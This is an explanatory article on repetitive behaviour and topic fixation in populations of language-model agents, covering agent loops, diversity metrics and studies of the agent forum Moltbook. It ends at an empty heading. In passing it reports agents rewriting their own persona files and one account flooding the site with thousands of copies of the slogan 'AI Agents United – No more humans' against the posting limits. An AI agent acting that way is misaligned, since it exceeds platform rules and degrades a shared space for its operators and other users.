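# Repetitive behaviour and topic fixation in populations of interacting language-model agents

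## What do repetition and topic fixation mean among language-model agents?

A language-model agent shows repetitive behaviour when it reuses the same phrases or carries out one action over and over, and topic fixation when it keeps returning to one subject even though others are available. An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can read, remember and act without a person prompting each step. Where agents read and answer one another, as on Moltbook, a social network whose posters are agents, a whole population can also concentrate on a few subjects. Developers have proposed using groups of models for engineering, creative writing and scientific research, and Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, argue that a persistent narrowing of ideas could limit what such groups discover.

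### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text, called the *context*, and gives a probability for every *token* that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce a sentence, software runs the model, picks one token according to the probabilities (usually with some randomness), adds it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. Researchers call this process *autoregressive* generation. In symbols, each token xₜ comes from a distribution p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where the earlier tokens include those the model has already produced. If the context is "The harbour lights went" and the software picks "dark" over "out", every later token depends on "dark".

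The numbers inside the function, its *weights*, are set by training, and ordinary use does not change them. Two runs of the same model can therefore differ only because of random token choice, software settings and context. If an agent seems to have picked up a habit since last week, and nobody has swapped or retrained the model, the habit must have come from the text in its context.

A chatbot waits for a person to write. An agent has a loop around it that supplies the next input, and usually a *memory store*, notes that the agent writes in one cycle and reads back in later ones. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such designs, writes the loop as two equations:

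aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π chooses an action aₜ based on the new input xₜ, its current goals gₜ and whatever the reading procedure R retrieves from the memory Mₜ. The writing procedure U then updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback oₜ from the environment and any reward signal rₜ. Because each action affects what is stored, and this in turn affects later actions, a single bad entry can affect many later steps, as Du points out.

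### One cycle on a forum

OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps and a computer's files, is a concrete example of what these symbols stand for. Researchers at Northeastern University run several OpenClaw agents, and Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the plain text files that hold an agent's identity, instructions and memories, which the agent can edit. Suppose that an agent named Juniper runs on this kind of software and posted about lighthouses on an invented forum yesterday.

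1. A timer starts Juniper. This is the *wake-up cycle*. Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* the timer fires every thirty minutes, or every hour with some kinds of login, and the run takes place in the agent's main session. The earlier conversation comes along with it, so yesterday's lighthouse sentences are already in the context. An owner can choose a fresh session for each run, which closes this path. For Moltbook the rhythm is slower: the software developer Simon Willison quoted an installation instruction that has agents check the site once four hours or more have passed, and record the time of the visit in memory.

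2. The software loads the *standing prompt*, the instructions or persona description that go into the context every time the agent runs. In OpenClaw's *System prompt* these include a persona file and a long-term memory file, which the program normally inserts on every turn. An owner may have written the persona, but the agent may have rewritten it since. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starting text for that file, contains the line "This file is yours to evolve." If Juniper last week added "I write about lighthouses", its own old output now returns with the standing of an instruction.

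3. Juniper retrieves notes. The model keeps nothing between sessions except what it has saved to disk, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, and the search tool finds notes by meaning as well as by exact words. A query about the sea brings back yesterday's entry, "Lighthouse post did well, write more about the keepers." Here old output returns as a plan.

4. Juniper reads its *feed*, the selection of other agents' posts that the platform shows it. Three of them answer the lighthouse post and repeat its phrase "patient light". Juniper's words have come back under other names. The remaining posts are also model output, some of it perhaps from the same model that Juniper runs on.

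5. Juniper writes a new post. Each token goes back into the context as soon as the software has picked it, which makes this the shortest return path of all. Once the post is up, it enters the feeds of other agents and becomes part of their input.

6. Juniper saves a note, "Second lighthouse post published, theme of patience." The next search can find it.

7. Replies and votes arrive after the run has ended. A reply brings back a version of Juniper's words at the next waking. A vote contains no words, but it may lift the post in the feed, and Juniper may copy the score into its notes, so that a judgement on old output becomes input as well.

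None of these paths makes repetition inevitable. They can carry a note to write more about lighthouses, but also a note such as "lighthouses done, choose something else". Lack of memory can also cause repetition. Du gives the example of a coding assistant that has no record of last week and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday. As a precaution, OpenClaw's default wake-up prompt instructs the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and during one kind of automatic note-saving, the software rejects paragraphs copied from existing notes. That check only compares strings of characters, so it misses paraphrases.

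### Four patterns

We need several terms because copying a paragraph is different from paraphrasing it. *Lexical repetition* is the reuse of the same words or phrases by one agent or many. A program can detect it without analysing meaning.

An *action loop* is the repetition of the same action without progress. For example, an agent might start a long computation and then check its status every second. OpenClaw's standing instructions to models include one against polling like this while waiting for another agent to finish. Opening two hundred pages of search results is not an action loop, because each page gives the agent more results.

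*Topic fixation* is one agent's persistent return to a narrow set of subjects when it could discuss others. *Topic concentration* describes a population whose output is mostly about a few subjects, whether or not any single agent is fixated. People easily confuse the two, and a few hard cases show why the distinction matters.

A weather bot whose owner told it to post only forecasts may use nearly the same wording every day. Its lexical repetition is then high, but it is not fixated, because its instructions allow no other subject. If the owner had told it to join in whatever the forum was discussing, the same posts would clearly show fixation. An observer needs the standing prompt to distinguish the two cases, and on a public platform usually only the owner has it.

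Suppose each of a hundred agents discusses only one subject, and no two share a subject. The population then covers a hundred subjects, although every agent is narrow. If the agents could have changed subject but did not, each may be fixated, but the population is not concentrated on any one subject. If their owners assigned the subjects, there is neither fixation nor concentration.

If a hundred agents start on different subjects and all end the week on machine consciousness, the population is concentrated. Each agent is also fixated only if it keeps returning to that subject while other subjects remain open. A population can therefore be concentrated without any fixated agents, for example if a hundred agents post once each, all on the same subject. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) found a similar pattern on the site Moltbook. The study separated long-standing members, active in at least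 10 of 18 weeks, from everyone else in 31 communities. In some communities, language grew more alike overall because the mix of participants had changed, but the long-standing members' own language did not converge significantly in any of these. The study measured similarity of language, which is broader than choice of subject, but in both cases a trend across the population is weak evidence about any individual agent.

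The last case is an agent that finds new words for the same idea. Juniper might follow "patient light" with "the virtue of a steady lamp" and then with a parable about a watchman. A search for repeated phrases would find little, even though the posts all make the same point. Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and repeated this three times for each of five models. The number of different words kept growing to the end, but by their measure the meaning of the text soon stopped moving away from where it began, and separate runs stayed close to one another. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely. An agent can also repeat words without fixating on a topic, for example by opening every reply with the same compliment, whatever the subject.

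### When persistence is the job

Much of an agent's usefulness comes from repeating tasks. OpenClaw's own examples of recurring tasks include checking an inbox every thirty minutes and a calendar every two hours, which an owner would want done the same way each time. A research agent that spends a month on one protein may also be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* draws on the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents pursue shared goals, to describe how this persistence can become a problem. Agents do not tire or get bored, which is useful as long as somebody can say when the task is done. An open-ended goal may have no such point, and the agents then come up with their own signs of completion, which are often wrong.

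Returning to a subject can reasonably be considered a fault when neither the instructions nor any new information calls for it and it takes the place of something useful the agent could have done. Applying this test requires a judgement about purpose, which can't be made by counting words or subjects. The test also depends on whether the agent has a way to do nothing. In OpenClaw, an agent that finds nothing needing attention can reply with a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards, so no message is sent. An instruction to post at every visit would remove that option and cause some of the resulting repetition.

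"Fixation" here means a pattern of behaviour that an observer can count in an agent's output. The word sounds psychological, but using it here does not imply that the agent wants, enjoys or feels anything, or that it doesn't. If Juniper writes "I cannot stop thinking about lighthouses", that counts as one more post about lighthouses.

### The difference from model collapse

*Model collapse* occurs when developers train a new model on text from an earlier model, train another on the output of that one, and so on. Readers who have heard that AI systems degrade when trained on their own output have usually heard of this process, which is different from repetition and topic fixation among interacting agents. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with the first formal account, and adds that the field still has no general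 definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 publications. Under one, any rise in a model's error on real data counts as collapse. Others require that rare cases vanish from the output, or that its variety shrink toward zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues show the mechanism with a toy version borrowed from Shumailov's work. The first sample of numbers comes from a bell curve. Each round estimates the curve's centre and spread from the current sample, then draws a new sample of the same size from the estimated curve. Every estimate has a small sampling error that carries into the next round, and over many rounds the spread shrinks to zero while the centre drifts. Researchers disagree about how much this threatens real models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that many prominent experiments discard all earlier data at each generation, which they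 consider unrealistic, though they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

Each round of that process trains a new model. In a population of agents, the weights can stay fixed while the agents' output returns to them through contexts, notes and feeds. Kong and colleagues observed their narrowing without any retraining. Narrowing through context can begin within one long conversation, and deleting the notes and starting a new session removes the text that carried it. If a model loses variety during training, the loss affects every session. Narrowing through context could also lead to such a loss if developers trained a later model on what agents had posted.

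### Closed loops and attractors

A *closed loop* is a setting in which agents receive only text that they or other agents produced. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) studied a minimal closed loop, in which two models answered each other from a seed sentence, with no system instructions, no shared memory, and replies of at most 50 tokens. Many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept producing text similar to what they received. Forums are rarely this closed, because owners, news pages and search tools bring in outside text. Results from closed loops may therefore overstate how repetitive agents become on a platform with a steady supply of news.

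Researchers use *attractor*, a term from the mathematics of changing systems, for a pattern of conversation that agents regularly reach from different starting points and then stay in. Similarly, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Twenty conversations that begin with different questions, arrive at mutual thanks and remain there are evidence of an attractor, while a single conversation that drifts into mutual thanks is only an anecdote. If the agents' owner wrote the subject into every standing prompt, their staying on it is weak evidence of an attractor, because they all started there.

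### Candidate causes

Several mechanisms could produce these patterns, and experiments could help tell them apart. A language model may tend to continue whatever its context already contains. In that case a single agent fed its own output should narrow too, and Kong and colleagues did see a similar levelling-off with a single model. Conversation between models may add to the narrowing, for instance if each agrees with and elaborates on what the other has just written. A closed group may run short of new material, in which case supplying outside text should help. Agents may also have a *shared disposition*, a common tendency that comes from sharing a model, training or instructions, and this would lead agents that have never interacted to the same subjects. If memory stores and standing prompts keep reintroducing a subject, clearing or rewriting them should allow the agents to move on. *Social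 influence*, a change in one agent's behaviour caused by what other agents did, should weaken when an experimenter hides the other agents' posts and votes.

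## How are repetition and fixation measured?

To test any of these causes, researchers need to measure how repetitive an agent has been or how narrow a population's conversation has become. Some measures count words, some compare meanings and some count topics. A transcript can use varied words to express a narrow range of ideas, so a claim that agents repeat themselves is hard to assess without knowing which measure was used.

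### Counting words

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, give the standard formula for lexical variety:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / number of all n-grams

The line "the patient light waits for the patient light" has eight words, five of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 5/8, or 0.63. It has seven pairs of adjacent words, but "the patient" and "patient light" each occur twice, so only five pairs are different and its distinct-2 score is 5/7, or 0.71. A lower score means more repetition.

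The score also depends on length, because common words recur in any long text. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) sampled sets of 2,000 subtitle sentences at a range of lengths and found that the score fell sharply as the sentences got longer. Words drawn from an artificial distribution gave the same result. An agent that starts writing longer posts will therefore seem more repetitive even if its habits have not changed, unless the observer compares equal amounts of text.

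*Jaccard overlap* compares two texts. If A and B are their sets of words, it is the number of words the texts share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two posts with the content words {patient, light, harbour} and {patient, light, storm, keeper} share two of their five distinct words, so their Jaccard overlap J is 0.4. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* used 1 − J as the distance between consecutive replies. A distance near zero means that a reply uses almost the same words as the one before. Jaccard overlap ignores word order and frequency, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" overlap completely.

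File compression gives another way to find repetition. Compression programs shorten a text by replacing repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, used this to check whether Moltbook agents fill in a template:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is the length of a text after compression, and xy is the two texts joined. The value is close to 0 if x and y are identical, because the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed length, and close to 1 if they are unrelated. Shekkizhar and Earle averaged this value over 30 random pairs of each agent's comments. They did not use it to compare comments with posts, because the median comment had only 22 tokens and at that length the compressor's fixed overhead obscures the signal.

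Compression can also find repeated sentence patterns. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) presents a software package that compresses the sequence of parts of speech as well as the words. "The keeper lit the lamp" and "The sailor tied the rope" share no content words but have the same sequence of parts of speech.

All these measures miss paraphrase, such as Juniper's move from "patient light" to "the virtue of a steady lamp".

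### Comparing meanings

To catch paraphrase, researchers convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. They then treat two such lists, u and v, as arrows and compare their directions:

cosine distance = 1 − cos(u, v), where cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 1.

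Kong and colleagues used this distance to build three measures. They divided each simulation into intervals of ten rounds and computed one embedding for the text of each interval. If eᵢₜ is the embedding for interval t of run i, then:

- *within-run diversity* = 1 − cos(eᵢₜ, eᵢ₁), the distance from where the run began
- *step-to-step distance* = 1 − cos(eᵢₜ, eᵢ,ₜ₋₁), the distance from the previous interval
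- *cross-run diversity* = the average of 1 − cos(eᵢₜ, eⱼₜ) over all pairs of runs i and j

Each measure can mislead if used alone. If a conversation jumps from lighthouses to gratitude in its second interval and stays on gratitude, its within-run diversity remains high to the end, though it has been stuck almost from the start. Step-to-step distance would reveal this, but it would not reveal that a conversation is alternating between two subjects, because every step is then large. Cross-run diversity falls when separate runs end up on the same subject, as one would expect with an attractor, but it stays high if each run gets stuck on a different subject.

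The early jump is a practical problem because it can account for most of a measured gain in diversity. When Kong and colleagues trained a small model to vary its output, within-run diversity rose by 0.403 when measured from the first interval. Measured from the second interval, the rise was 0.094 and no longer statistically significant.

One embedding per interval also hides how much ground the interval covers. Ten posts on one subject and ten posts on ten subjects could have the same average position. The *Vendi score* measures this breadth. Friedman and Dieng start with n texts and fill an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, where each text has a similarity of 1 with itself. They then compute the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. These are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the collection spreads over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

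VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is n if all n texts are completely different and 1 if they are all the same. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s = 0.5, these are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75, meaning the pair counts as 1.75 completely different texts. Kong and colleagues divide the score by n to compare it across samples.

The average distance between all pairs of texts is a simpler measure than the Vendi score, but it rises less and less as variety grows. With two equally common and completely different kinds of text, the average is 0.5. With four kinds it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875. The Vendi score doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8.

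Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of this kind. They distinguished *variety* (how many categories a collection contains), *balance* (how evenly the texts are spread over them) and *disparity* (how different the categories are from one another). They built series of five datasets in which only one of these properties changed, then checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did reasonably well on simulated data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half. The Vendi score did better, and graph entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best overall.

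Cross-run diversity is also an average pairwise distance, so this criticism may apply to it, though perhaps only in part, because each of these datasets held 10,000 sentences and a cross-run score compares a handful of long texts. Su and colleagues also found that no measure responded to only one of the three properties. A falling Vendi score could therefore mean that some subjects disappeared, that one became dominant or that all of them moved closer together.

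All these measures depend on the embedding reflecting meaning. Kong and colleagues checked this by having two language models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of intervals without seeing the distances. Rated similarity fell as distance increased, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. This is good support, but the raters were also language models and could share some of the embedding model's weaknesses. The choice of embedding model also matters. In tests by Su and colleagues, average pairwise distance detected balance poorly with one embedding model and well with another.

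### Counting subjects

Distances show that texts are alike without showing what they are about. For that, researchers use a *topic model*, software that sorts texts into topics without a list of topics to start from. A common type, *latent Dirichlet allocation*, treats a topic as a set of word probabilities and a text as a mixture of topics. Others group embeddings into clusters. Either type gives each topic k a share pₖ of the posts, and two formulas summarise the shares:

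entropy H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Herfindahl index = Σ pₖ²

Entropy (H) measures how uncertain the topic of a randomly picked post is. Its unit is the *nat* when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, is the probability that two posts picked at random with replacement have the same topic. Both can be converted into an *effective number of topics*, the number of equally common topics that would give the same value. This number is exp(H) for entropy in nats and 1 divided by the Herfindahl index.

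Suppose Juniper's forum has ten posts, six about lighthouses and one each about tides, recipes, chess and tax. Lighthouses have a share of 0.6, and each other topic has a share of 0.1.

Herfindahl index = 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, or 2.5 effective topics

H = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.31 + 0.92 = 1.23 nats, or 3.4 effective topics

If each topic had two posts, the index would be 0.20 and the entropy 1.61 nats, and both would give 5 effective topics.

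The answers 2.5 and 3.4 are both correct. Squaring shrinks small shares to almost nothing, so the Herfindahl index mostly reflects the biggest subject, while entropy gives more weight to the rare ones. The index is therefore better for detecting whether one subject dominates, and entropy for detecting whether minor subjects are disappearing. Both effective numbers belong to a family called the *Hill numbers*, which ecologists use to count species. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to the rest of that family, so that similar items no longer count as entirely separate.

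Topic shares, by contrast, ignore how similar subjects are, so lighthouses and tides count as two subjects, just as lighthouses and tax do. They also ignore order. Six lighthouse posts in one afternoon give the same shares as six spread over a month with other subjects in between, but only the second pattern is a persistent return to the subject. Detecting topic fixation therefore also requires the sequence of posts. Kong and colleagues addressed this by also measuring how much the mixture of topics changed between neighbouring intervals.

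### Separating narrow agents from a narrow population

The effective number of topics on a whole platform does not reveal whether its individual agents are narrow. Entropy can be split to show this:

H(topic) = H(topic given agent) + I(topic; agent)

H(topic) is the topic entropy of all posts pooled. H(topic given agent) is the average of the agents' individual topic entropies, weighted by each agent's number of posts. I(topic; agent), the *mutual information*, is how much knowing which agent wrote a post reduces uncertainty about its topic. The table applies these measures to five agents that post equally often, with values in nats.

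| Five agents | H(topic) | H(topic given agent) | I(topic; agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has one topic, all different | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Each spreads evenly over the same five topics | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |
| All have the same single topic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each of the five agents posts only about its own topic, the pooled entropy H(topic) is at its maximum, and you can see that every agent is narrow only from H(topic given agent), which is zero. The pooled entropy is the same when all five agents cover these topics equally, but then knowing which agent wrote a post doesn't help predict its topic. The population as a whole is concentrated only when H(topic) is low.

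A population can also narrow while every agent stays as varied as before. If agents with different specialities start writing about the same topics, mutual information falls, which lowers the pooled entropy, but each agent's own entropy can stay the same. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) make a similar distinction with embeddings in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*. They had groups of two, three or five models discuss short thematic labels for online comments, and estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the labels, roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary. They note that the group's intrinsic dimension can drop below those of the individual models when the models settle on similar labels, even if each model's own labels remain varied.

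The split is reliable only with enough posts per agent. An agent with a single post has an entropy of zero, however wide its interests. If every agent posted once, all the entropy would appear as mutual information and the population would look like a set of specialists, so researchers usually set a minimum number of posts. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, calculated how evenly Moltbook agents spread their posts over communities only for agents with at least five posts. Even over five posts, an agent that picked at random among five equally likely topics would show an average entropy of 1.12 nats, well below the true 1.61. Researchers can check for this bias by shuffling the agents' names among the posts and recalculating. Any mutual information that remains comes from the small number of posts per agent, and only mutual information above that level is evidence of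 specialisation.

A low value of H(topic given agent) does not prove fixation, since a weather bot that is only allowed to post forecasts would score zero. Splitting the entropy this way also cannot show whether agents became alike by influencing each other or through a common cause. Distinguishing the two requires an experiment.

### Detecting action loops

Detectors of action loops usually work from the log of an agent's actions. A simple detector stores each action with its inputs and result, and raises an alarm when the same combination occurs more than a set number of times within a recent stretch of the log. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* applied the same idea to text. Its rule marks a conversation as repetitive when the distance between consecutive outputs stays below a cutoff for three steps in a row, so one accidental near-copy does not count. The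 researchers chose the cutoffs by comparing the rule's output with their own hand labels for a set of runs, so the rule still needs testing on other runs.

A detector that compares only neighbouring steps misses an agent that opens a file, closes it and opens it again. To find such cycles, it has to compare each action with actions two or more steps back. A detector that requires exact matches also misses repetition when small details change. For example, an agent that checks a long computation every second may get a different time stamp with every result, so no two log entries are identical. A detector that ignores results would catch this case, and one that ignores small differences in inputs would catch an agent retrying a failed command with a new file name. But looser matching would also flag an agent paging through search results, where only the page number changes.

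The detector therefore needs to check for signs of progress, such as a new file, a newly passing test or information the agent had not yet seen. It should also exempt scheduled work, such as a regular inbox check, or count its repetitions only within a single wake-up cycle.

### How the numbers can mislead

A growing vocabulary is weak evidence of new ideas. The running total of different words in a conversation can never fall, and it would rise even if someone drew words at random. Kong and colleagues calculated how much it would rise under random drawing, using each run's own word frequencies. After 500 rounds, the conversations had used 3,572 different words on average, compared with 3,382 expected from random drawing. The agents added new words faster than chance, especially late in the runs, but the amount of text alone explained most of the growth. The effective number of topics in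 the same conversations fell.

Embeddings can rate nonsense as similar. At a very high *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, the models in the same study produced disconnected fragments. One model's vocabulary grew about 36-fold compared with the lowest temperature, but its cross-run diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.02, as though separate runs meant nearly the same thing. Nonsense was instead rated as diverse when the model that the researchers had trained to vary its output broke down into different repeated gibberish in each run. This raised cross-run diversity, and only reading the transcripts revealed that nothing had improved. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a separate measure of quality, which would help in both cases.

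The results of a topic model depend on its settings. Ayan first analysed a sample of 100,000 Moltbook posts with a method that leaves out texts belonging to no dense cluster. This excluded 52% of the posts. Ayan then switched to *k-means*, which assigns every post to one of a preset number of clusters, here 300. The resulting topics were fairly even in size, so an entropy calculated over them would suggest a broad spread of subjects. But when Ayan grouped the topics into themes, 29% of the posts fell under AI, agents and tooling. Both descriptions are accurate at their own level of detail, so effective numbers from models with different numbers of topics are not comparable. The direction of a change can be less sensitive to these settings. Kong and colleagues repeated their topic analysis with six different numbers of topics and ten random starts for each, and found narrowing in all 60 runs.

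A few prolific accounts can dominate a count. If Juniper wrote all six lighthouse posts in the earlier example and four other agents wrote one post each, the Herfindahl index over posts would still be 0.40. Counting each agent once would give 0.20, because the five agents have five different subjects. The choice between counting posts and counting agents can change the results on Moltbook, since Ayan found that 1% of agents wrote almost a third of all posts, and Shekkizhar and Earle found one agent that commented 1,002 times on a single post. Copied posts can also dominate a count. More than 60% of the posts that Ayan collected were transactions in digital tokens, mostly near-identical lines of code. It makes sense to remove them when studying what agents talk about, but copying is also a form of repetition, so a study of lexical repetition should report results with and without them.

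Text length affects embeddings as well as word counts. Kong and colleagues compared single messages by models with single Reddit comments and found that the comments were on average 0.327 further from the opening message. Adjusting for message length reduced the gap to between 0.209 and 0.250, depending on the formula.

### What to compare a score with

Scores need a baseline, such as matched human conversation, to show whether a conversation is unusually narrow. Kong and colleagues compared Reddit discussions with conversations among groups of three agents, using six questions and 20,000 tokens of each discussion. The normalised Vendi score was 0.562 for people and 0.249 for the models. However, each Reddit thread had many more than three contributors, and more writers bring more points of view. Adjusting statistically for the number of contributors reduced the gap from 0.313 to 0.225. The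 researchers treat this as a robustness check, and a comparison with three people talking at the same length would be stronger evidence.

Random pairing shows how much similarity arises by chance. Shekkizhar and Earle subtract from each comment's overlap with its own post the comment's average overlap with ten random posts:

specificity = J(comment, its post) − average of J(comment, random post)

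A comment that would fit under any post scores about zero. Ayan made a similar comparison with embeddings and found an average cosine similarity of 0.182 between comments and their own posts, against 0.117 for random pairs. The 0.182 would be hard to interpret without the random-pair baseline, which shows that the connection is small but real. With 50,000 pairs in each group, almost any difference would be statistically significant, so the size of the gap is more informative than the significance test.

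The baseline for claims about interaction is a single model that receives only its own output. Comparing a group with this baseline requires enough runs to detect a difference. Kong and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of cross-run diversity by leaving out one run at a time, and found an average standard error of 0.066 with three runs and 0.033 with six. With only three runs per condition, a comparison of cross-run diversity can easily miss a modest difference between a group and a single model.

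## How narrow is the talk of agents on public platforms?

Most of the public evidence comes from Moltbook. It is newer than Chirper.ai, another site for agents, but far larger, and researchers began copying its posts within days of its launch. Their findings seem to conflict. Some researchers describe agents that write a great deal about themselves and answer one another with stock phrases, while the largest collection includes posts on food, sport and quantum physics.

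### How Moltbook works

Moltbook has the layout of Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called *submolts*. Matt Schlicht launched the site in late January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. In June the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, 206,839 of them as human-verified.

To join Moltbook, a person sets up an agent and claims it with a public post on X. The agent then reads and writes through the site's API, using a secret key. Anyone with the key can post under the agent's name, and at first Moltbook could not check whether a model or a person had written a text. In February it added a garbled-text puzzle that models solve faster than people, though a person can use a script to send the puzzle to a model.

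Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, which was created by Peter Steinberger and formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Owners choose the language model, and outsiders usually cannot identify it. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected the files of one typical agent and counted about 25,300 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions, notes and recent history in its context before any post by another agent. A typical post adds about 200 tokens. Each time the agent wakes, it also fetches Moltbook's instructions again, which include advice to "upvote generously" and to put engagement ahead of new posts.

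### What agents write about

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, studied the first five days. They collected 44,411 posts and 12,209 submolts from before 1 February and had GPT-5.2 sort the posts into nine categories. The model's labels were 92% accurate on 381 posts that people had labelled. Socialising was the biggest category, with 32% of posts, partly because many agents introduce themselves on arrival. General opinions made up 20%, technology 12%, and agents' reflections on their own identity, memory or existence 11%.

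They also report that conversation broadened quickly, with entropy over the nine categories rising from 0 on 27 January to 2.55 bits (5.9 effective categories) on 31 January. The starting value means little because it seems to describe a single post, which always has an entropy of zero. The daily totals for 28 to 31 January add up to 44,375, one fewer than the number of posts they labelled. Socialising did fall from 62% of posts on 28 January to 32% on 31 January, but there were only 39 posts on 28 January.

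Dube and colleagues downloaded 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents from the 100 largest submolts, covering 27 January to 18 February. A topic model found 733 substantive topics in the English posts, and a language model then sorted these topics by what they refer to. Topics in which agents discuss their own identity, abilities or experiences made up 10.4% of the total but contained 21.3% of the posts. On average, these topics had about 2.3 times as many posts as the others.

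This comparison depends on how finely the topic model divides each subject. If posts about machine memory resemble one another more than posts about markets do, the model will group them into fewer, larger topics. The 21.3% share of posts about agents themselves is less sensitive to this. Another 63% of posts concerned outside matters. Self-reference made up 47% of posts on community and social matters and 44% on philosophy, but only 5% on economics and finance and 1% on lifestyle and wellness.

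Posts about "outside matters" can still be about agents. For example, a post comparing two databases for storing agents' notes need not refer to its author. One of the researchers coded 300 posts by content, allowing several codes per post. Of these, 103 were about the agent's own work, about 120 promoted something or tried to build a following, 105 dealt with philosophy, psychology, governance or similar subjects, and 93 were about science and technology, mostly AI and cryptocurrency.

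### Floods, tokens and stock replies

A single account can produce much of the repetition on a site. Jiang and colleagues grouped posts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and most of the groups came from very few accounts. An account called Hackerclaw posted 4,535 near-copies of slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans", less than ten seconds apart, although the site's rules allowed one post every thirty minutes. These copies made up a tenth of all posts in the collection and distorted the topic counts. GPT-5.2 labelled only 1,496 posts as spam, so at least 3,000 of Hackerclaw's copies must have been counted under other topics, perhaps opinion or socialising.

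Token minting produced far more repetition. Outside developers introduced a scheme called MBC-20, in which an agent claims units of a digital token by posting a line of code with the token's name and an amount. A program outside Moltbook reads the posts and credits the tokens. Ayan collected 2.19 million posts from 27 January to 29 March and classed 1.38 million of them as token transactions. On 9 February, the busiest day, token transactions made up 96% of 371,221 posts. These transactions are weak evidence of what language models tend to discuss, because owners had configured their agents to mint. Fewer than 4% of the accounts that posted both minted tokens and took part in discussions.

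Stock phrases are much more common in comments than in posts. Dube and colleagues classed 47.9% of comments as low in substance, compared with 4.7% of posts, by looking for pleasantries, automated or promotional text, and replies that address a post without adding anything. They also give a higher figure of 62.3% for comments, but this includes another 14.4% for which the topic model found no topic, and a comment that fits no topic isn't necessarily empty. They have not checked their detection method against human judgement, so these percentages are rough.

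Shekkizhar and Earle asked whether comments respond to the post above them. They merged three public datasets, with 800,730 posts and 3.5 million comments from 27 January to 17 February, and examined about 50,000 post-comment pairs. By their specificity measure, 65% of the comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post. Paraphrase explains only part of this, since embeddings showed a meaningful connection in 29% of the comments that had no content word in common with their post.

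They also had a language model judge 2,000 pairs, and it labelled 28% of the comments as spam and 22% as off-topic. They deliberately drew three quarters of the pairs from comments with zero or negative specificity, so these figures do not estimate the shares on Moltbook as a whole. Among the comments with high specificity, the model labelled 43% as substantive.

Later comments in a thread added fewer new words. On average, 32% of the words in the fifteenth comment were new to the thread, compared with 10% in the thirtieth. Some decline is inevitable because any discussion soon uses up the common words, and Shekkizhar and Earle give no figures for human threads. Agents stayed closer to the text when they replied to another comment, though such replies made up only 5% of all comments. Among these replies, 27% shared no content words with the comment they answered, while 56% of comments made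 directly on a post shared none with the post.

Ayan considers the comments shallow but relevant, since they are on average closer in meaning to the post they reply to than to a random one. This is compatible with Shekkizhar and Earle's result, because a minority of responsive comments is enough to raise the average.

A few accounts also dominate the comments. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collected 405,707 comments up to 5 February and found that four accounts had written 32% of them. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and nearly all their dated comments came on 5 February. Li concludes that one operator ran all four. The 32% applies only to the comments Li collected; Ayan counted 4.4 million on 5 February alone. Over the whole period Ayan studied, 0.16% of posts received 53% of all comments, mostly short, formulaic replies from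 a handful of bots.

### Why some counts look narrow and others broad

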